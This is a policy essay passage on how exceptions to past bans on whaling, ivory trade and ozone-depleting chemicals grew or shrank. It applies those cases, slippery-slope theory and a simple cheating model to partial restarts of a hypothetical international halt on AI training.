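| Whales caught | 1986 | 1987 | 2005 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, scientific permits | 0 | 273 | 1,243 | 640 | 0 |
| Norway, under objection | 379 | 373 | 639 | 454 | 581 |
| Subsistence hunts | 357 | 291 | 389 | 307 | 365 |
| All recorded catches | 6,727 | 1,856 | 2,319 | 1,573 | 1,390 |

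Scientific whaling was a minor activity until the moratorium. Japan killed 840 whales under scientific permits in the 31 years before it, or about 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. In 2005, Japan killed 46 times that yearly average. Iceland also used permits to kill an average of 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989, and exported most of the products to Japan, according to EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by campaign groups.

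Japan argued that the convention gave it a right to do this research and that scientists had to kill whales to determine their age and diet. Opponents called it disguised commercial whaling. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme in March 2014 by 12 votes to 4. The court accepted that the programme broadly involved science, but found its design and conduct unreasonable for its stated aims. Japan had paid little attention to non-lethal methods and had not properly justified the number of whales it planned to kill. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on them.

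The judgment ended that programme but left the exception in place. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic the next season, then started a new programme and killed 335 the season after. This was more than in any of the old programme's last three seasons, when activists disrupted the hunt.

In 2019 Japan left the IWC, as the convention allows. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic, its largest hunting ground. Its total catch fell from 640 whales in 2018, when it hunted under the exception for science, to 270 in 2022. The drop fits the critics' view that science was not the main purpose of the earlier hunts, but does not prove it, because leaving the Antarctic could also explain the smaller catch.

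The exceptions weakened the moratorium without undoing it. Total recorded whale catches fell to 621 in 1992, rose to 2,319 in 2005 and have since declined. The 2005 figure was about a third of the catch in 1986, when Japan and the Soviet Union were still whaling commercially under objections. Subsistence catches, the only one of the three exceptions with limits set by the IWC, were almost the same in 2022 as in 1986.

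### Two legal sales of ivory

In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned international trade in African elephant ivory. They have since approved two one-off sales of government stockpiles, which came mainly from elephants that had died naturally. In 1999 Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sold about 50 tonnes to Japan. In 2008 those three countries and South Africa sold 62 tonnes to China and 45 to Japan. Supporters expected legal ivory to take business from poachers. Opponents feared that it would make buying ivory more acceptable and help smugglers disguise illegal tusks.

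In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) tested these predictions with records of dead elephants from 77 sites in Africa and Asia. For each site and year from 2003 to 2013, they calculated the share of carcasses that poachers had killed, which is less affected than a raw count by changes in elephant numbers or in how hard rangers search. They then adjusted for lasting differences between sites and looked for a sudden change in 2008, when CITES approved China as a buyer.

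The average share of elephant deaths caused by poachers rose from 0.34 before 2008 to 0.50 afterwards, including a jump of 0.13 in 2008. If the share is p, poachers kill p/(1 − p) elephants for every one that dies in another way, so the jump from 0.34 to 0.47 raised that ratio from 0.52 to 0.89, an increase of 72%. Hsiang and Sekar lowered the estimate to about 66% because rangers found slightly fewer other deaths in 2008. They also describe how a legal market can hide illegal goods. China required a photo identity card for every legal carving larger than a trinket, but dealers kept the cards after a sale and reused them for carvings made from smuggled ivory.

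Experts who advise CITES on its elephant data called the study fundamentally flawed. Their *Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) argued that poaching had been rising steadily since 2006 and that the apparent jump came from giving small sites too much weight. The experts also said that other events, such as the global financial crisis, could have increased poaching at the same time.

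In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma found the 2008 jump in the share of carcasses that were poached only at sites with few carcasses. Seven large sites accounted for more than half of the poached elephants in the data. At the smallest sites, one carcass could change the share a great deal, and reclassifying seven carcasses as natural deaths made the jump statistically insignificant. The price of raw ivory also did not change markedly that year.

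In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), Hsiang and Sekar replied that giving more weight to sites with more carcasses barely changed the jump, which was 0.128 instead of 0.129. But they weighted each site by its average count over the whole period, while their critics used the count for each year. They also denied having said that the sale was the only cause. Steady prices do not show whether the sale had an effect, because cheaper smuggling would lower the price and stronger demand would raise it, so the two could cancel out.

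The claim of a 66% increase is too fragile to rely on because it concerns a single event and depends on reasonable but disputed choices about the data. But neither side found the lasting fall in poaching that supporters of the sale had predicted.

The legal exception itself did not keep growing. CITES barred the four sellers from proposing another sale for nine years. In 2025, members voted 81 to 22 against Namibia's request for permission to trade, with 14 abstentions, as Steynberg and Smit report in *CITES votes no to Namibia’s ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*. But if Hsiang and Sekar are right, even a small, tightly limited exception can encourage the activity a ban forbids.

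### One ozone treaty, two opposite results

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One is methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical" uses. To get an exemption, a country must show that it has no technically and economically feasible alternative and that it is looking for one. Experts review the request and can recommend a smaller amount. The treaty's members then decide, usually for one year at a time.

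This exception started large and then shrank, although PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides, had warned that allowing economic arguments would invite more use. In 2005, the first year of the ban, sixteen countries received exemptions for 16,050 tonnes, including about 9,500 for the United States. The approved amount fell to 9,161 tonnes in 2007, 2,343 in 2011 and 3.86 in 2024, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). It rose briefly in 2015, when developing countries began to need exemptions. For 2025 the panel received a single request, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery in Canada.

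These figures overstate the decline somewhat. TEAP, the treaty's technical panel, suspects that countries hold about 1,000 tonnes in unreported stocks, which some farmers may be using instead of applying for exemptions. A separate exception lets exporters and importers fumigate traded goods to stop pests from spreading. It has no limit on the amount used, and countries have used roughly 10,000 tonnes a year under it for most of the past two decades.

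The treaty is also much looser with feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics and refrigerants. It does not count feedstock towards a country's production limits. The negotiators assumed that little would escape and that feedstock use would decline. Instead, it grew by 163% worldwide between 2000 and 2024, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries produced almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out substances in 2024. Most of that was presumably feedstock, since the other exceptions are far smaller.

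The harm done by this growth is disputed. Much of the growth came from HCFC-22, which damages ozone less per tonne than older chemicals. Measured by potential damage to ozone, feedstock production in 2022 was still below its 1993 level. But Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* describes a study in which Stefan Reimann and colleagues estimate that factories typically leak 3.6% of production, compared with the 0.5% that negotiators had assumed. They estimate that continued emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by seven years. Companies in the European Union report losses of about 0.03%, which suggests that better-run plants could avoid most of these leaks.

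The closest equivalent in AI is using models internally to build other models. An exemption for this use would also assume that little escapes, and OpenAI's July break-in already makes that doubtful.

Countries have found it hard to tighten the feedstock exception. According to the campaign group EIA, India and Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of a proposal at the members' meeting in late 2025, and questioned its value and purpose.

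### What separated growth from shrinkage

| Exception | What happened | Ceiling set by other countries? | Could reviewers or members refuse? | Who had to make the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear tests by the three original members | 136 by the end of 1963, 1,199 afterwards | Only on size, from 1974 | No | Opponents |
| Scientific whaling by Japan | Rose from 273 a year to 1,243, then fell to 640 | No | No | Opponents |
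| Subsistence whaling | 357 in 1986, 365 in 2022 | Yes | Yes | Hunters' governments |
| Ivory sales | About 50 tonnes, then 107, then none | Yes | Yes, for each sale | Sellers |
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | Fell from 16,050 tonnes a year to 3.86 | Yes | Yes, usually every year | Users |
| Ozone-damaging feedstock | Grew by 163% | No | No | Opponents |

A numerical limit seems to keep an exception from growing only if someone other than the user sets it. Japan's research whaling permits also specified numbers, but Japan chose them. Subsistence hunters had to stay within limits set by the IWC, and their catch hardly changed.

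Reviewers also need the power to refuse an exception. The IWC's scientists examined Japan's research plans for decades, but Japan could ignore their advice. By contrast, a farmer whose government failed to get a critical-use exemption could not legally buy new methyl bromide for that use. The yearly deadline also mattered, because an exemption ended unless the country reapplied and justified it.

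If an exception continues by default, the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit it. Australia needed almost four years in court to stop one whaling programme. Under the critical-use rules, users had to justify their exceptions, so a delay or a weak application hurt the user.

Substitutes may explain as much as the rules do about whether exceptions grew. Farmers gradually found other fumigants and growing methods, so they needed less methyl bromide each year. Without those alternatives, reviewers might have kept approving the same tonnage. Nuclear weapons designers had no comparable substitute for test explosions until computer simulation improved. Whale researchers could answer many questions with skin samples and sightings, yet Japan's permit catches grew. Substitutes therefore seem to limit exceptions most when users have to explain why they are not using them.

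Four bans cannot show which of these features matters most, because the features tended to occur together. Strict rules may also be partly a sign that an exception was going to shrink anyway, since governments accept ceilings and yearly reviews more readily for activities they can live without. The nuclear powers, for example, would probably have refused to sign a treaty that let other countries decide how many underground tests they could hold.

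The critical-use system for methyl bromide is still the best template among these exemptions for an AI exemption. A developer could apply each year for a fixed amount of training compute and explain why existing models could not do the job. But a yearly allowance would work less well for AI than for a pesticide. The damage from methyl bromide depends mainly on the total tonnage, so a generous allowance one year matters less if later ones are small. A single approved training run could produce a dangerous model, and a smaller allowance the next year would not remove it.

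## Does a partial restart hold, or does it slide into a full one?

A partial restart can hold for years, but it will probably slide into a full one if the permitted work makes the forbidden work cheaper or more tempting. No AI halt has lasted long enough to test this. Some exceptions to older bans grew and others shrank, so it helps to consider separately what makes an exception grow and what keeps it limited.

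### When one step really leads to the next

People often oppose a small change because they fear it will lead to a big one. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a legal article that long predates today's AI, Volokh (2003) thinks this fear is sometimes justified, but asks how the first step would cause the next. He defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which a person might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make decision B, which that person opposes. The usual reply is that a society sensible enough to draw a line today can draw another tomorrow, but a sensible line between A and B doesn't protect that person if other voters would rather draw it beyond B.

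Volokh gives the example of a city considering street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. A proposal for the full system fails with 42% of the vote, but a proposal for simple cameras passes with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to their cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the result they like least.

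A restart that let companies sell existing models could work the same way. American voters backed nearly all of November's measures to restrict data centres. Some of them might oppose a return to training mainly because it would require more data centres, and they would lose that reason once companies had built those data centres to serve customers.

Many feared slippery slopes lack such a mechanism. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: the police would know where the guns are, and registration might give them legal grounds to search those homes. He also says a middle position is stable as long as the people on each side prefer it to the opposite extreme. If 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want simple ones and 30% want a full system with face recognition, the middle group can join one side to install cameras and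 the other to block face recognition.

A legislator deciding on a partial restart should therefore estimate how many people who now oppose a full restart would support one after the partial restart had begun.

### How an exception to an AI halt could grow

An exception creates companies whose income depends on it, and they can spend some of that income lobbying to widen it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already do against regulation, and cites a case in which one apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. But a company that sells a specialised medical system might lobby to keep the halt, because it could lose its customers if general models started improving again. An exception is probably safer if most of the companies using it don't aim to build frontier models.

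Definitions can stretch because detailed rules are tiring to apply. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* mentions American obscenity law, where the Supreme Court came within one vote of ending the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test seemed so difficult to administer. Officials deciding whether a chemistry model that also writes code is still "narrow" would have similar trouble, and each applicant could cite the last approval. The AI Futures Project accepts that under Plan A, its proposal for slow AI development under an American–Chinese deal, countries would have to "muddle through" such disputes case by case. Deciding case by case is flexible, but it produces many precedents.

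The reasons officials give for one exception can also be used to justify others. Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that public policies usually need a justification, and that slippery slopes work through those justifications as well as through the actions themselves. If a regulator approves a cancer model because it will save lives, the developer of a general medical model can use the same argument. That developer would find the regulator's reason much harder to reuse if it were that the cancer model learned only from protein sequences and needed less than 10^22 FLOP.

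An existing exception can also change what people believe. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people may conclude from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are probably sound. After two years of permitted AI work without incident, many people would probably decide that the remaining limits were unnecessary, even if those limits had prevented incidents.

Some effects of an exception outlast it. Nobody can take back knowledge or downloaded weights, so the next restart begins from a more advanced point. Even an unchanged cap allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so a government might find out only after passing that number.

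Commenters discussed an extreme version of this problem in response to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One wanted to keep new AI methods secret, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another asked what would keep the deal stable if both governments learned a method so efficient that either could run superintelligence without the other noticing. The first replied that secrecy would mainly delay that situation. After that, each government would have to hold back without being able to check on the other, which requires much more fear of the technology than signing a verifiable deal does.

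Small steps are also easy to miss. If a regulator raised a compute cap by 10% every three months, no single increase would make much news, but after five years the cap would be 6.7 times its original level. Volokh thinks busy people often have good reason to ignore small changes, and those who do object risk looking petty or extreme. A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing, with each increase, the total change since the halt began.

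### Exceptions can also keep a halt alive

Refusing every exception also has risks. Volokh notes that blocking a first step may cause a backlash against the people who blocked it, which could bring about the outcome they feared. A halt that banned all use of AI would turn hospitals, software firms and more than a billion users against it. Barnett wants people to be able to keep using existing models partly because this would make restraint politically easier.

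The AI Futures Project goes further and recommends that training itself resume slowly under Plan A. *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide to the plan, quotes the plan's authors as saying that even a well-run full halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". They cite the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and fell apart after about thirty years. If a halt is going to end anyway, they would rather development resume early, with inspectors present, than restart later in a chaotic race.

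The paper argues for a partial restart only tentatively. It says a full halt would be better if the deal is stable and if training stronger models early would do little for safety or would be too risky. The case for a partial restart therefore depends on how long governments can cooperate and how much researchers would learn from the new models. People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about both.

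The pressure-relief argument is also easy to abuse, because any company that wants an exception can warn that the halt will collapse without it. A useful test is whether the exception would satisfy the people demanding it. A hospital that keeps its diagnostic software has most of what it wanted and may stop campaigning. A company that wants to build superintelligence would not be satisfied with a slightly higher cap, and would use the extra computation to get closer to its goal.

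Public relief can also weaken support for stricter limits. Moving nuclear tests underground ended most of the fallout, and it probably ended much of the public's interest in a complete ban. Governments that want a partial restart to be temporary should therefore decide what comes next while people still care.

### Two states deciding whether to cheat

A simple model from game theory shows how an exception can either weaken or strengthen a deal. Two states have agreed to limit AI, and each year each state either complies or cheats. The payoffs measure how much a state values the result of one year:

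- **R** is what each state gets if both comply.
- **T** is what a state gets if it cheats while the other complies.
- **P** is what each state gets if both race.

T is larger than R, which is larger than P. A state that complies while the other cheats gets less than P. Once either state has cheated, both race in every later year.

The last ingredient is w, the weight that a state gives to next year compared with this one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that the situation will last. A state that always complies gets

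R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

A state that cheats gets T once and P in every year after that:

T + wP/(1 − w)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

| Deal | T | R | P | Lowest w at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An exception that makes cheating more rewarding | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| An exception that makes compliance more rewarding | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
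| An exception that does both | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.625 |

Suppose a government values next year at 90% of this year and sees a two-in-three chance that the situation will last until then. Its w is 0.6, so it would comply with the deal that has no exception and with the deal whose exception raises only R. It would cheat under either deal in which T is 9.

Letting both countries use existing medical models mainly raises R, because each benefits without getting much closer to a forbidden model. Letting them train models just below the limit raises T, because a state that decided to cheat would already have the staff, a working cluster and a nearly finished model. Many exceptions would raise both. With these numbers, an exception that raises R by 1 can raise T by up to 2 before cooperation becomes harder.

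An exception can also make violations harder to detect, because banned training is easier to hide in a busy data centre with permission to train some models than in an empty one. If the other state took two years to notice, the cheating state would collect T twice, and the lowest w in the first row would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71.

The model has serious limits. Its numbers are invented and stay the same every year, but the reward for cheating would probably grow as the forbidden AI models became more valuable. It also leaves out that real governments contain people with different interests, and that governments sometimes forgive a violation or accuse an innocent rival. Even if w is high enough to make cooperation possible, two states will still race if each expects the other to.

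The model's most serious problem is that it relies on punishment in later years. If a state cheated and superintelligence gave it a permanent and decisive advantage, the other state could no longer punish it. But cheating might also be worth less than the model assumes. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that advanced AI is much more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are, because the owner could lose control of it. A government that believed this might value T below R, and would then have no reason to cheat. Whether a deal survives could therefore depend more on what leaders believe about the danger than on the deal's exceptions.

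### Several exceptions at once

The number of exceptions matters too. Suppose an exception has a 10% chance each year of turning into a full restart. The chance that it lasts ten years without doing so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With three such exceptions and independent risks, the chance that none does so in ten years is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Halving the yearly risk to 5% would raise these figures to about 60% and 21%.

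The risks would probably not be independent. A new president or a sudden Chinese advance could end all the limits at once. If the three exceptions always failed together, the halt's chance of lasting ten years would be 35%, the same as with one exception. If officials stretched the definition of a narrow system, companies might demand equally generous treatment under the other exceptions, and the halt's chance of lasting ten years could fall below 4%. An exception that satisfied a large group of users could instead make the others less likely to fail. The yearly risk might also change, for example by rising as companies bought more chips.

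This calculation leaves out the risk that a halt without exceptions would collapse. If that risk were 15% a year, a full halt would have only a 20% chance of lasting ten years, and an exception that lowered the total risk to 10% a year would help. If a full halt's risk of collapse were only 5% a year, an exception that brought the total to 10% would make collapse more likely.

Nobody can measure these risks, but the AI Futures Project has estimated one for its own plan. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant. Friedman treats the figure as evidence that the plan assumes away its political problems. The risk is high for a plan the project recommends, but not clearly worse than what the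 project expects from a full halt.

### The pull of states outside a deal

A country that limits its own AI development has to worry about countries that don't. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the MIRI agreement, thinks a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. A deal that only some states joined would slow down the cautious ones and leave the reckless ones to continue. Companies in member states would lose business to less regulated foreign competitors and would press their governments to leave. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved abroad could greatly help a project outside the deal.

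The team's answer depends on controlling chips. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could deny new chips to everyone else, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out. Members would have access to shared computing clusters and would ban imports of AI services from non-members. The research ban would also apply to members' citizens abroad. The team calls going it alone a "visible, difficult, losing bet", but if an outside state still came close to superintelligence, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware.

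This is a plausible way to deal with small countries, but it works only if the countries with the most chips and chip factories have joined. The team says the deal could also fail if a member state raced to build superintelligence, expecting to succeed before anyone could stop it. Other members that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and race too. Outsiders could also look for ways to train models with fewer chips, although the team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

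The AI Futures Project worries mostly about China. If negotiations failed, Lifland would combine a slow American restart with efforts to slow China. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, China would catch up more slowly than one would expect from the present gap. The effect would shrink as China got closer, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

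Signing a deal does not end the competition either. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success, and concludes that it would not be worth starting. A reader objected that China could gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. This objection is fair if getting caught has few consequences, but weaker if discovery would end the deal and restart a race that China expected to lose.

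A third country can also break up a deal between two others. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this partly to Russia's war in Ukraine and partly to American concern that the US arsenal was too small given the nuclear buildup by China, which was not a party to the treaty. An American–Chinese deal on AI could fail similarly if a third country acquired enough chips, so the two governments should agree in advance how they would respond.

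### Rules that slow the slide

A numerical ceiling is a good defence against stretched definitions, because an official can check a number without deciding what "narrow" means. Volokh argues that constitutional rights can help in a related way, by setting a firm limit that lets voters accept a modest change without fearing an extreme one. Without such a limit, people may reject a change they like because of what might follow, which he calls the "slippery slope inefficiency". Cautious legislators might therefore accept a medical exception they would otherwise block if a treaty set a ceiling that no country could raise alone.

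An expiry date helps prevent an exception from growing unnoticed, provided the date applies to the exception. Under Finke's five-year plan, it applies to the halt itself. However, renewal can become a formality, and companies that have built a business on an exception will argue that it is too late to end it. Refusing renewal would be more realistic if terms were short and initial allowances were small.

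The strength of a snapback depends on what happens if governments disagree. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled this well. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite opposition from Russia and China. But both countries refused to recognise them, and the sanctions could not remove what Iranian engineers had learned about enriching uranium.

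Plan A includes a physical snapback called "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the new data centres would be destroyed if the deal collapsed, for example with kill switches controlled by the rival. Kokotajlo warns that without it, a collapse after years of chip production could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The threat of destruction would reduce the reward for breaking the deal, but governments might hesitate to destroy such expensive property, and a false alarm would be disastrous. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, thinks building these data centres makes sense only if both inspections and destruction are reliable. If either is doubtful, it would be safer to limit the number of chips from the start.

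Making applicants prove their case helped to shrink the methyl bromide exemption, and it also helps against lobbying. But if the regulator never accepts any proof, exemptions can't relieve pressure.

Separate votes on each step protect less against a slide than they seem to. In Volokh's camera example, they made the slide possible, because the full system would have failed in a single vote. The second step had 60% support, so requiring a two-thirds majority would have stopped it. A legislature could likewise make each relaxation harder to pass than the last, though this would also block some safe relaxations.

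Another option is to make the next step expensive. Volokh suggests that a city could deliberately buy cameras that do not work with face recognition. For AI, the equivalent would be data centres that can run models but not train them. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop inference-only kits for existing sites. Such equipment would have to resist tampering by its owners, but it would remove the main way selling existing models prepares companies to train new ones.

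Governments could also pair a relaxation with a new restriction. Volokh's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests coupling proposals to reduce the fear that one side's victory will lead to another. For example, a bill could allow larger medical models while lowering the cap for general ones. Companies would then struggle to present the vote as the first of many victories, and supporters of the halt would have less reason to oppose the bill.
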